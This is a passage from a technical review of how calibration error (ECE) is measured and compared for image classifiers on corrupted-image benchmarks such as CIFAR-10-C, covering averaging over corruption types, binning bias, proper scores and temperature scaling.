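| *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2026) | Those of CIFAR-100-C | Each | Mean, with results by type | – |

### Tests with few intensities or none

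The protocol depends on a scale of intensity, which many other tests lack. Salvador and colleagues also tested their methods on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles: art, clip art, product photographs and ordinary photographs. They trained a network on one style and tested it on another, for all 12 ordered pairs. The pairs replace corruption types but have no intensity levels, so the result is a single column of 12 values and their mean.

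That column shows that when there is no curve to look at, the choice of summary can change which method looks best. Salvador and colleagues' simpler method has the lowest ECE on six of the 12 pairs. TransCal, an older method that gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the test images, has the lowest on five. But TransCal has the lower average ECE, 11.3% against 12.5%, because its ECE is much lower on some of the hardest pairs.

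Language models raise the same difficulty. Khan and Misri's groups of questions, for instance, differ in size and in the number of answer options, and no group is a stronger version of another. A researcher can still average the ECE over groups or datasets, but the average can't show whether calibration steadily worsens as inputs move further from the training data, which is what the 2019 design was mainly meant to measure.

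Researchers can test segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a street scene, on images artificially corrupted at chosen strengths. But a test with only two strengths gives a single difference, so it can't distinguish a steady decline from a sudden one. Neighbouring pixels also tend to be wrong together, so predictions for a million pixels give much less information about the ECE than predictions for a million separate photographs.

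Some methods output a set of labels instead of one label with a probability. The set is meant to contain the true label for, say, 90% of pictures, and the share for which it does is called coverage. Averaging coverage over corruption types can hide errors, because values above the target offset values below it. Averaging the ECE doesn't have this problem. If coverage is 80% in fog and 98% on brightened pictures, the mean is 89%, very close to the target. A coverage study should therefore average the distances from the 90% target, which gives 9 percentage points here.

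### Which numbers can't be compared

Different summaries of the same predictions can give widely different values, as they do for the 2019 vanilla network on CIFAR-10-C. The mean below, which covers all 80 test sets, comes from Krishnan and Tickoo's means at the five intensities, which are 0.098, 0.139, 0.183, 0.236 and 0.315.

| Summary of the same network's ECE | Value |
|---|---|
| Median over all 80 test sets | 0.127 |
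| Mean over all 80 test sets | 0.194 |
| Median over 16 types at intensity 5 | 0.302 |
| Mean over 16 types at intensity 5 | 0.315 |

A paper could appear to cut calibration error by more than a third, without improving anything, if it compared a new method's mean over all intensities with an older method's mean at intensity 5. Means over 12, 15, 16 and 19 corruption types aren't comparable either, and nor is an average of separate ECEs comparable with one ECE on pooled predictions. Krishnan and Tickoo also report UCE, which compares the error rate with a normalised measure of uncertainty over all classes. UCE values aren't interchangeable with ECE values. For the vanilla network on ImageNet-C at intensity 5, the mean UCE is 0.383 and the mean ECE is 0.194.

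Even figures with the same definition can differ for reasons unrelated to the method. In Zou and colleagues' paper, temperature scaling has an average ECE of 16.0% on ImageNet-C at intensity 5 in one table and 7.7% in another. The 16.0% is for the 2019 ResNet-50, and the 7.7% is for a ResNet-152 with a different training history and different calibration images. A new method that scored 10% on the ResNet-152 could seem better than temperature scaling if compared with the 16.0%, although it would be worse than temperature scaling on the same network.

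Comparisons are safest within one table whose methods use the same networks, test sets and bins. To compare across papers, a researcher can recompute every number from released predictions with one script, as Krishnan and Tickoo did. That removes differences in bins and averaging, but the networks still differ unless the new method starts from the same trained weights.

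## What does an average over corruption types hide?

Suppose someone tests two methods on four corruption types at one intensity. Method A has an ECE of 0.10 on every type. Method B has an ECE of 0.02 on three types and 0.34 on the fourth. Both have a mean ECE of 0.10.

A user of method A can allow for an error of about ten points in all conditions, while a user of method B gets nearly exact probabilities until the fourth corruption type appears. If B is overconfident on that type, an answer with 90% confidence may be right only 56% of the time. The equal means reflect equal risks only if the four types are equally common and the harm is proportional to the ECE. If the harm grows with the square of the ECE, method B's average harm is almost three times method A's (0.029 against 0.010).

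### How much one network's ECE varies

*Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) lists the ECE of a ResNet-18 trained only on clean images for each of the 19 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C. The family means below cover only the main types, not the extra ones.

| Family | ECE on the main types | Family mean | ECE on the extra type |
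|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 57.6%, shot 50.2%, impulse 51.2% | 53.0% | Speckle 43.2% |
| Blur | Defocus 28.2%, frosted glass 31.2%, motion 21.1%, zoom 24.4% | 26.2% | Gaussian blur 40.7% |
| Weather | Snow 14.3%, frost 22.7%, fog 17.4%, brightness 4.7% | 14.8% | Spatter 16.9% |
| Digital | Contrast 43.5%, elastic 12.4%, pixelation 36.9%, JPEG 14.6% | 26.9% | Saturation 5.5% |

The mean ECE over all 19 corruption types is 28.2%, but only three types are within five percentage points of it. The ECE on impulse noise is 3.6 times the ECE on snow, and the ECEs on Gaussian noise and brightness differ by a factor of 12. The table doesn't list the corruption intensity, but it is probably 5, because the network's average accuracy of 57.8% is close to the 55.8% that Zamyatin and colleagues found for a ResNet-18 at that intensity.

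The mean also hides how much the results vary between runs. The standard deviation is 6.7 points for Gaussian noise and 6.2 for Gaussian blur, but only 0.4 for the mean. If the types varied independently, the mean would have a standard deviation of about 0.8, so the smaller figure suggests that networks that did worse on some types did better on others. A retrained network could easily differ by seven points on Gaussian noise, which a reader could not tell from "28.2 ± 0.4" alone.

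A method can lower the mean ECE and still make calibration worse on most corruption types. Feature Restoration, the simpler of Eastwood and colleagues' two methods, adapts a trained network to unlabelled corrupted images. It adjusts every layer except the last until the network's internal features have roughly the same distributions as on clean images. On CIFAR-100-C, this lowers the mean ECE from 19.4% to 15.7% but raises the ECE on ten of the 19 types. On snow, the ECE doubles from 8.5% to 17.0%. The gains come mostly from types with a very high initial ECE, such as contrast, where the ECE falls from 37.8% to 14.0%.

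Their improved version, which adapts the early layers first, has an even lower mean ECE (14.5%) but is worse calibrated than the unadapted network on the same ten corruption types. Both versions raise accuracy on all 19 types, so there is still good reason to use them. But someone who chose either for its lower mean ECE and then worked mainly with snowy images would get less reliable probabilities than from the unadapted network.

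### Equal intensity is not equal difficulty

The ResNet-18 in the table classifies 91.4% of the brightened CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but only 25.9% of those with impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for such differences when they summarise classification errors. For each corruption type c, they add up the classifier's error rates over the five intensities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, the 2012 network:

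CE(c) = Σₛ E(c, s) / Σₛ A(c, s)

E is the error rate of the classifier under test, and A is AlexNet's error rate. CE stands for corruption error, which does not measure calibration. The mean corruption error is the average of CE(c) over the 15 main types. An invented example with two types shows the calculation.

| Error rate | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 4 | s = 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
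| Brightness, classifier | 20% | 22% | 25% | 28% | 35% | 130 |
| Brightness, AlexNet | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 70% | 260 |
| Fog, classifier | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 300 |
| Fog, AlexNet | 64% | 72% | 80% | 88% | 96% | 400 |

The corruption error is 130/260 = 0.50 for brightness and 300/400 = 0.75 for fog, with a mean of 0.625. The classifier's plain error rate averages 26% for brightness and 60% for fog, so fog is more than twice as bad by plain error rate but only 1.5 times as bad by corruption error.

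Dividing by AlexNet's error rate gives more weight to improvements on the corruption types where AlexNet had lower error rates. For example, lowering a model's error rate by 5.2 points at every intensity cuts the corruption error by 0.10 for brightness but by only 0.065 for fog.

Even after this correction, corruption error varies by type. ResNet-50 has a mean corruption error of 76.7%, with 57% on brightness and 89% on frosted glass. VGG-11 does better than AlexNet on average (93.5%) but worse on pixelation (107%).

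Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would work, even one that is always wrong, which would make the measure a plain average of error rates. Mean ECE is also a plain average, so the corruption types with the largest calibration errors contribute the most to it. For the ResNet-18 above, the three main noise types make up 20% of the 15 main corruption types but contribute 37% of the total ECE.

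Dividing by a baseline works less well for ECE than for error rate. AlexNet's error rate is already 43.5% on clean images, so the denominators in the corruption error are never small. A baseline's ECE can be close to zero, and then a small absolute difference becomes a large ratio.

In the CIFAR-100-C results, dividing Feature Restoration's ECE on each of the 19 corruption types by the unadapted network's gives an average ratio of 1.12. By this measure, Feature Restoration is 12% worse than no adaptation, although its mean ECE is 19% lower. Dividing the other way gives an average ratio of 1.20, so each looks worse when the other is the baseline.

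A baseline's ECE is also a poor measure of how difficult a corruption is, because it can stay low even when accuracy falls sharply. Listing accuracy next to ECE for each corruption type shows the difficulty directly, so no ratio is needed.

### Related types carry several votes

Laugros and colleagues found that the three main noises overlap strongly, but each counts separately in the average. The ResNet-18's mean ECE on CIFAR-10-C therefore depends on which corruption types researchers include and how they group them.

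| Types in the average | Share of noise | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 15 main types | 20% | 28.7% |
| 15 main types and speckle noise | 25% | 29.6% |
| 15 main types and saturation | 19% | 27.2% |
| The 17 types in Google's code for the 2019 study | 24% | 29.5% |
| All 19 types | 21% | 28.2% |
| 15 main types, with the three noises averaged into one | 8% | 25.0% |
| Average of the four family means | 25% | 30.2% |

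(The 17-type row assumes that "static_compression" in the code means JPEG compression.)

Going from 15 types to 19 changes the mean little here because each family gains one type, and two of the added types are hard for this network while two are easy. Adding only one type can matter more. The mean is 2.4 points higher with speckle noise added than with saturation added, but papers making either choice would report "the mean over 16 types".

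Double counting can also inflate the difference between two methods. On the 15 main types of CIFAR-100-C, Feature Restoration has a mean ECE of 16.1%, compared with 19.9% for the unadapted network, an advantage of 3.8 points. Averaging the three noise types into one before taking the mean reduces the advantage to 1.6 points. Without the noise types, the means are 15.2% and 15.5%, so nearly all of the method's advantage comes from noise.

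### Overconfidence and underconfidence look the same

Mean ECE doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident on a given corruption type. A single temperature can correct the errors on several types only if they are all in the same direction.

This example uses two invented two-class networks, each tested on two corruption types. To keep the arithmetic simple, each network gives the same confidence to every picture of a given type.

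| Network | Type | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Fog | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| P | Noise | 75% | 55% | 20% |
| Q | Fog | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Q | Brightness | 75% | 95% | 20% |

Both networks have a mean ECE of 20%. For network P, a temperature of about 3.4 lowers confidence to 60% on fog and 58% on noise, which leaves a mean ECE of about 1.5%. For network Q, the same temperature corrects the confidence on fog but lowers the confidence on brightened pictures to 58%, which is 37 points below the accuracy. No single temperature brings network Q's mean ECE below 18.5%.

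A signed gap, the average confidence minus the accuracy, would distinguish the two networks. It is +20 points on both corruption types for P, but +20 on one and −20 on the other for Q. The signed gap can miss errors that cancel within a type, so it is best to report it with the ECE.

Sometimes the accuracy and ECE are enough to tell whether the error is mostly overconfidence or underconfidence. Underconfident bins can't contribute more to the ECE than the overall accuracy, because their gap is accuracy minus confidence and confidence is never negative. On Gaussian noise, the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C has an accuracy of 27.7% and an ECE of 57.6%, so overconfidence must account for at least 29.9 points, which is more than half. On brightened images, where the accuracy is 91.4% and the ECE is 4.7%, the error could be mostly overconfidence or mostly underconfidence.

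Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 pretrained networks on satellite and aerial images and reported the signed gap as well as the ECE. The gap is positive for almost every network and grows with intensity, so a higher temperature would help in most conditions. The temperature they fitted on clean images made little difference on average. Under cloud at intensity 3, it changed the mean ECE of the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images from 0.400 to 0.403.

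The direction of miscalibration on clean images matters too. Of the 16 networks, Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE on clean images (0.064) but the lowest under cloud at intensity 3 (0.09), and temperature scaling then raised the cloud figure by 0.069. Swin-Tiny was probably underconfident on clean images, like EVA in Hekler and colleagues' tests, but ECE alone doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

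### Three corruption families kept apart

Lehmann and colleagues chose three corruptions with unrelated physical causes and report each one separately. Clouds and their shadows hide part of the scene, the sensor adds noise, and the satellite's motion blurs the image. The table shows their results at intensity 3, averaged over four classification datasets.

| | Cloud | Sensor noise | Motion blur |
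|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy, all 16 networks | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Mean ECE, pretrained on satellite or aerial images | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Mean ECE, pretrained on ordinary photographs | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| ECE of Swin-Tiny | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| ECE of ViT-L/16, a large Vision Transformer | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.04 |

At the same nominal intensity, mean accuracy under motion blur is more than four times that under sensor noise. Even within one family of corruptions, the same nominal intensity doesn't always mean the same physical damage, because Lehmann and colleagues adjusted cloud opacity for each dataset and noise for each type of sensor.

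Averaged over the three families, Swin-Tiny has a lower ECE (0.14) than ViT-L/16 (0.23). Under motion blur, however, ViT-L/16 has less than half of Swin-Tiny's ECE, and five other networks also have a lower ECE than Swin-Tiny.

The families also differ in how well a ranking by accuracy matches a ranking by ECE. In most conditions Kendall's tau between the two is about 0.4 to 0.6, so choosing an accurate network usually means choosing a fairly well-calibrated one. Under the strongest sensor noise, tau drops to about zero. Mean accuracy under that noise is 0.08, close to guessing, so the accuracy ranking may be largely random. Averaging over the families would show moderate agreement and hide this exception.

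Another ranking separates the families more sharply. Lehmann and colleagues ranked networks by how well their confidence distinguishes correct answers from mistakes, and compared this ranking with the one by accuracy. The two agree well on clean images (tau of about 0.73) and fairly well under motion blur. Under cloud and sensor noise they can reverse, with a tau as low as −0.53. In those conditions, the confidence of the more accurate networks tends to be a worse guide to which of their answers are wrong.

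Separate results can also make a general finding more convincing. The networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images have a higher mean ECE than those pretrained on ordinary photographs in all 15 combinations of corruption family and intensity. An average could have shown the same difference even if sensor noise alone had caused it. The separate results rule out that explanation, and also the explanation that these networks had seen too few cloudy images in pretraining.

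### Mixed types and single types

Separate ECEs for each corruption type still miss errors that cancel out within a type. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a calibrated model that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to each patient in a group. If everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do, the 60% matches the rate for the whole group but is off by 40 percentage points in each half.

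To look for such errors, they sorted the predictions of each of 15 public ImageNet networks into bins by confidence. A decision tree then divided each bin into regions according to the network's internal features. They used half of the images to choose the regions and the other half to compare accuracy between them. The grouping loss is larger when accuracy differs more between regions of the same bin.

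The main test set was ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects. After recalibration, a ConvNeXt network was well calibrated overall but strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in the other. The same effects appeared on ImageNet-C, but there was little or no grouping loss on the clean ImageNet validation images. Recalibration did not change the grouping loss, because it adjusts all images with the same confidence in the same way.

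Their decomposition of the grouping loss also shows how a mixture of corruption types differs from a single type. For squared error, with the type as the grouping:

grouping loss of the mixture = average grouping loss within types + variance between types

The last term is the variance of the types' accuracies at a given confidence. If a test set has equal numbers of foggy and brightened pictures, all classified with 80% confidence, and accuracy is 60% on the foggy ones and 95% on the brightened ones, each accuracy is 0.175 from the mean and the term is 0.175² ≈ 0.031. The term is zero for a test set of foggy pictures alone and is never negative, so a random mixture has at least as much grouping loss as its component types have on average.

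Testing each corruption type separately keeps calibration errors on different types from cancelling out, but errors within a type can still cancel. Suppose a network gives 70% confidence to its prediction on every foggy picture, but is right on 90% of those where the fog misses the object and on 50% of the rest. If the two groups are equally large, accuracy on foggy pictures is 70% overall, so the ECE for fog is zero and fog adds nothing to the mean.

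### When results by type support the average

An alternative is to report every corruption type separately. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) compares a new kind of ensemble with older ones on CIFAR-10-C. Its appendix plots accuracy, NLL and ECE against intensity for each of 18 corruption types, which makes 54 plots. Readers can look up any type, but they have to average the curves by eye to find out which method does best overall.

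The main text of the same paper shows only one corruption type, labelled Gaussian noise in the text but Gaussian blur in the caption. The text is probably right, since Gaussian noise is the only one of the 19 types missing from the appendix. Either way, a single type is a weaker basis for a general comparison than an average over all 19.

An average ranks two methods reliably if one has the lower ECE on every corruption type. Any weighting of the types then gives the same order, so neither double counting nor unequal difficulty can reverse it. If one method is better on most types but not all, a table of ECE by type shows how extreme the weights would have to be to reverse the ranking.

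*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* includes such a table for a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100-C. The method, QaTS, gives each prediction its own temperature, based on where its confidence ranks among those of clean calibration images. At intensity 5, QaTS has a mean ECE of 9.89%, compared with 32.96% for the uncalibrated network and 29.27% for ordinary temperature scaling. It has a lower ECE than both on all 15 corruption types, so the average correctly ranks it ahead of them whatever mix of these corruptions a user expects.

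The closest competitor is FeatClip, which limits the size of the network's internal features and has a mean of 10.65%. QaTS has the lower ECE on 11 of the 15 types. The supplement describes QaTS as the strongest on all types, but FeatClip is slightly better on the other four:

| Corruption type | QaTS | FeatClip |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 18.74% | 18.68% |
| Shot noise | 19.67% | 19.63% |
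| Impulse noise | 20.29% | 19.87% |
| Frosted glass blur | 14.87% | 14.04% |

The differences between QaTS and FeatClip on Gaussian and shot noise are too small to matter with 10,000 test images. The largest difference is on contrast, where QaTS has an ECE of 19.63% and FeatClip 23.22%. Without contrast, QaTS still has the lower mean ECE, by 0.57 points instead of 0.76.

FeatClip is better by 0.34 points on average on its four types, and QaTS by 1.17 points on the other 11. If the types within each group are weighted equally, FeatClip has the lower weighted mean only when its four types carry more than about 78% of the total weight, compared with 27% in the plain average. Someone who expects mostly noisy pictures can treat the two methods as tied on calibration, but QaTS is better for most other mixtures.

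## Can calibration error be compared between models of different accuracy?

The constant classifier described earlier, which gives every CIFAR-10 class a probability of 10%, stays perfectly calibrated under corruption. If it always answers "cat", it is right 10% of the time for every corruption type and intensity, because 10% of the images in each test set are cats. Its mean ECE is therefore zero at every intensity, which is better than every method in the 2019 study, even though its predictions don't depend on the image.

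Published results include milder cases. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) adjusted the confidence of networks that adapt to unlabelled images during use. On CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, one adapted ResNet-101 had an ECE of 5.6% and an accuracy of 19.4%, while another had an ECE of 6.6% and an accuracy of 55.8%. Ranking by ECE puts the first network ahead, although few people would choose it.

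### What the Brier score adds

As on clean images, the constant classifier's Brier score equals the uncertainty term, which is 0.90 for every CIFAR-10-C test set. All seven methods in the 2019 study score better than this at every published quartile, and the worst figure in the table is 0.747, the vanilla network's 75th percentile.

Subtracting a published Brier score from 0.90 gives resolution minus reliability error. At the median, this difference is 0.475 for the vanilla network and 0.601 for ensembles. At the 75th percentile, it falls to 0.153 for the vanilla network and 0.328 for ensembles.

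Strong corruption can make the difference negative. Eastwood and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 that classified 27.7% of images with Gaussian noise correctly and had an ECE of 57.6%. If it was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 85%. Even if it had full confidence in every correct answer, its confidence in the wrong ones must then have averaged about 80%. A wrong answer with confidence c adds at least 2c² to the Brier score, so the network's score was at least 0.92, which is worse than the constant classifier would have scored on those images.

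A two-class example shows how the terms offset each other. Both classes are equally common, and the confident classifiers predict each class equally often.

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% confidence, right on 70% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 70% confidence, right on 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.42 |

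The second classifier has useful information about the labels, but its overconfidence exactly cancels the benefit. Recalibrating it restores that benefit. The first and third classifiers have the same ECE.

Ovadia and colleagues plotted resolution and reliability for their own methods. When they varied ensemble size on blurred images, reliability varied much less than resolution or the Brier score. This suggests that most of the change in the Brier score came from resolution, which ECE doesn't measure.

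On the advertising data, by contrast, growing reliability error caused most of the rise in the Brier score and largely explained the ranking of methods. Ensembles lost resolution fastest but had lower reliability error than the other methods over most of the range. Their ECE was only average, possibly because reliability error squares the gaps between confidence and outcome, which gives a few large gaps more weight than they have in ECE.

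Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, prove that ECE with squared gaps is the only version of its kind that fits a decomposition like this. A calibration figure reported next to the Brier score should therefore use squared gaps.

### Reporting accuracy next to ECE is not enough

The constant classifier is easy to spot because its accuracy is 10%. Chidambaram and Ge tested the method from Valdenegro-Toro's subtler example, which does not change accuracy. They measured a pretrained Vision Transformer's accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and used that value as its confidence on each of the other 40,000. They split the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes.

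| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 85.1% | 9.42% | 0.227 | 0.65 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 2.59% | 0.220 | 0.57 |
| Same figure for every picture | 85.1% | 0.18% | 0.275 | 1.45 |

The trick beats temperature scaling in a table with only accuracy and ECE, but it ranks last on both proper scores. Chidambaram and Ge note that many influential papers report little besides accuracy and ECE in their main text, and they ask that new work also report a proper score.

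Testing on corrupted images gives some protection against a model that achieves low calibration error by giving every prediction the same confidence, equal to its accuracy on clean images, because that confidence becomes too high as accuracy falls. But a method that estimated its accuracy separately on each corrupted test set could adjust the shared confidence to match at every corruption intensity.

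The proper score has to cover all the classes. Some papers treat confidence as a forecast of whether the answer is right, and compute a Brier score for that forecast alone. Chidambaram and Ge show that a classifier that is always wrong can do very well on this measure. With 1,000 classes, it could pick a wrong class every time and give that class a probability of 0.2%. The squared error of that forecast would be 0.000004 and the ECE would be 0.2%, but the full Brier score would be about 1.

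### Calibration error rises with classification error

Corruption usually raises both kinds of error. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for each model on each corrupted version of ImageNet, without averaging, and found a strong positive correlation within every family of models. For some families, a power law fitted well:

ECE = a × (classification error)^k

They regard a and k as a description of a family's calibration that goes beyond its ECE on any single dataset.

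Suppose, with invented values, that a is 0.3 and k is 1.5 for some family. A network that is wrong on 40% of the pictures should then have an ECE of 7.6%, and one that is wrong on 30% should have 4.9%. If a new training method cuts the error from 40% to 30% and the ECE from 7.6% to 6%, a paper could report better calibration, even though the new network's ECE is higher than the 4.9% that the family's curve predicts for its accuracy.

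Part of the link between accuracy and calibration error is arithmetic. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy in an overconfident bin can't exceed the share of wrong answers in that bin. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is at most its error rate. Such a network can have an ECE of at most 5 percentage points if it is wrong on 5% of clean images, but up to 45 points if fog raises its error rate to 45%.

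Accuracy doesn't explain every difference in ECE. At intensity 5 in Zamyatin and colleagues' rerun, Monte Carlo dropout was slightly more accurate than the deep ensemble but had a higher ECE.

Nam and colleagues tried to remove the effect of accuracy from the comparison by computing ECE separately for correct and incorrect predictions. They tested TENT, which adapts a network by making its predictions on unlabelled test images more certain. On CIFAR-10-C, ECE rose with corruption intensity for both groups.

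Computing ECE separately for correct and incorrect predictions measures average confidence, not calibration error. Among correct predictions, accuracy is 100% in every bin, so the ECE is 100% minus the average confidence. Among incorrect ones, accuracy is zero, so the ECE is the average confidence. A perfectly calibrated classifier with 80% confidence on every picture would get 20% on the first measure and 80% on the second. The study's results therefore show that stronger corruption made the network less confident when it was right and more confident when it was wrong.

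That is worth knowing, but accuracy comes back as soon as one asks about calibration:

average confidence − accuracy = (error rate × ECE on wrong answers) − (accuracy × ECE on right answers)

If a network has an ECE of 0.10 on its right answers and 0.60 on its wrong ones, its mean confidence is 90% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Overall, such a network is underconfident by 3 percentage points if it is 90% accurate, but overconfident by 18 points if it is 60% accurate.

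### Small bins inflate the estimate

Chance also raises the measured ECE, by different amounts for different models. Suppose a calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions, each with 50% confidence. The number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5, so the measured accuracy differs from the confidence by about 4 percentage points on average, and ECE counts that gap whether the accuracy is above or below the confidence.

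For a bin of n predictions with true accuracy p, the expected gap from chance alone is about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The gap grows with the number of bins, because each bin holds fewer predictions, and is largest when accuracy is near 50%. The table gives the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier on 10,000 images, assuming that each bin has the same number of predictions and roughly the same accuracy.

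| Accuracy | 15 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 4.0% |

As corruption lowers accuracy from 95% to 50%, this classifier's measured ECE more than doubles, even though it stays perfectly calibrated. The upward bias shrinks again if accuracy falls well below 50%, as it often does on badly corrupted ImageNet images.

Minderer and colleagues derive the inflation for squared gaps, which are easier to handle. Let A be 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and let C be the confidence. The measured gap in bin i is the average of C − A over its nᵢ predictions. The expected square of any estimate is the square of its true value plus its variance, so the measured squared gap is too large by

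(1/nᵢ) × (Var[A] + Var[C] − 2 Cov[C, A])

Var[A] equals α(1 − α), where α is the accuracy in the bin. The covariance equals α(1 − α)δ, where δ is the difference in average confidence between correct and wrong predictions. The inflation is then

(1/nᵢ) × (α(1 − α)(1 − 2δ) + Var[C])

(Their lemma has 1 − δ, but the proof gives 1 − 2δ, as the formula above implies.) Above 50% accuracy, a more accurate model has less inflation. If its confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones better, δ is larger and the inflation falls further.

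The number of bins can therefore change which model looks better. The table shows two invented models tested on 10,000 pictures. Each model's accuracy and true gap are the same in every bin. The last two columns give the square root of the expected squared gap.

| Model | Accuracy | True gap | Measured with 10 bins | Measured with 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 88% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| Y | 76% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 4.5% |

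Minderer and colleagues observed this in real networks. They applied temperature scaling to variants of one ResNet family that differed in size and pretraining. ECE then varied almost linearly with classification error, but whether the more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated depended on the number of bins.

For absolute gaps, the inflation matters mainly when calibration is good. If the true gap in a bin is 20 points and chance moves the measured gap by 2 in either direction, its absolute value still averages 20. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) confirms this pattern with simulated models of known calibration, where the bias is larger for the better-calibrated models.

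Wang and Aitchison warn against comparing ECE at intensity 5 for a related reason. ShiftMatch, their method for adjusting a network's internal signals, had the highest accuracy in their tests, while deep ensembles had the lowest ECE. They say ECE is difficult to compare when accuracies differ so much, though one could read the result as slightly worse ECE in exchange for much higher accuracy. In their example, a more accurate model makes fewer predictions with middling confidence, so chance causes larger gaps between confidence and accuracy in those bins and raises the model's ECE.

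That argument is the opposite of Minderer and colleagues' and leaves out the bin weights. If a bin holds 1,000 of 10,000 predictions and has 50% accuracy, the expected gap between confidence and accuracy from chance alone is 1.3 points, which adds 0.13 points to the ECE. With only 100 predictions, the gap grows to 4 points, but the bin's weight falls from a tenth to a hundredth, so it adds only 0.04 points. Emptier middle bins therefore make a calibration plot noisier without raising the ECE. The warning is still sound, because the ECE's inflation depends on accuracy and because ECE is linked to error.

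### Estimators with less inflation

Replacing the bins with a smooth curve doesn't remove the bias, because taking the absolute value still turns errors in the curve into apparent miscalibration. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) proposes corrections for a measure that uses a smooth curve.

In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead split the test data, fit a correction on one part, and use it to judge whether each prediction in the other part is too high or too low. If the correction lowers an 80% prediction, that prediction counts +0.80 when the event doesn't happen and −0.20 when it does. For a calibrated model these values average to zero, since the event happens 80% of the time. Misjudging the direction can only lower the expected result, so the estimate is on average no higher than the true calibration error.

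The test used classifiers for tabular data, with simulated labels so that the true calibration error was known. For absolute error with two classes, most estimators that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the true value in 69% to 98% of trials. The variants of the new method overestimated it in 13% to 34%.

The older estimators were nevertheless better at ranking the eight models on each dataset by this error. Inflation doesn't change a ranking if it is similar for every model, and splitting the data misses some miscalibration. Many of these classifiers were well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012 in the two-class case, so the results apply more to clean images than to severely corrupted ones.

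### Fifteen test sets from the same photographs

Averaging over 15 corruption types doesn't reduce the inflation. If chance adds one point to the ECE of each type, it adds one point to the mean.

Averaging reduces random variation, but by less than it would if the test sets were independent. All 75 corrupted sets that Minderer and colleagues used come from the same 40,000 photographs. If a sample happens to contain many dogs in odd poses, a network will probably do worse on it in fog, snow and noise alike, so the ECEs for different corruption types tend to be too high or too low together.

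Let σ be the standard error of the ECE on one type and ρ the correlation between the errors on any two types. The standard error of the mean over K types is

σ × √(1/K + (1 − 1/K)ρ)

With 15 independent test sets, the standard error of the mean would be 0.26σ, where σ is the standard deviation for a single set. With a correlation of 0.5 between sets, it is 0.73σ, about the same as with two independent sets. At that correlation, adding more corruption types could not bring it below 0.71σ.

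A researcher can estimate the uncertainty in the mean ECE from the predictions by repeatedly resampling the photographs with replacement, keeping all corrupted versions of each photograph together, and recomputing the mean each time. Resampling each corrupted set separately would treat the sets as independent and make the error bars too short.

Using the same photographs helps when comparing two methods or two corruption intensities, because much of the effect of an unusually hard sample cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

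### Comparing methods at their best temperature

A method can have a low ECE on corrupted images just because it lowers confidence everywhere. Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4 networks with different amounts of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, networks trained with smoothing had the lowest ECE, and the best amount of smoothing depended on the corruption intensity. After each network's temperature was fitted on clean images, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every intensity. Smoothing had shifted the confidence without making the network more robust.

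In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only after giving every method its best temperature. They split the test set randomly in half, fit the temperature on each half and score the method on the other, then average the results over five such splits.

Temperature scaling changed some of the rankings on clean images. Averaging an ImageNet ensemble's predictions over altered copies of each picture worsened its log-likelihood without temperature scaling but improved it with scaling. Scaling also removed much of the difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks.

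The 2019 study applied temperature scaling only to the vanilla network. A comparison in this style would also apply it to the ensembles, dropout networks and variational networks. For ensembles, the temperature should calibrate the averaged prediction, since averaging calibrated members can make the result underconfident. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes fitting one shared temperature for all members.

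Under corruption, the choice of images used to fit the temperature also matters. *Aggregating Soft Labels from Crowd Annotations Improves Uncertainty Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (2022) adopts Ashukha and colleagues' measure and states that the temperature must be fitted on data like the training data. For tests on corrupted images, this means fitting it on clean images, as in the 2019 study.

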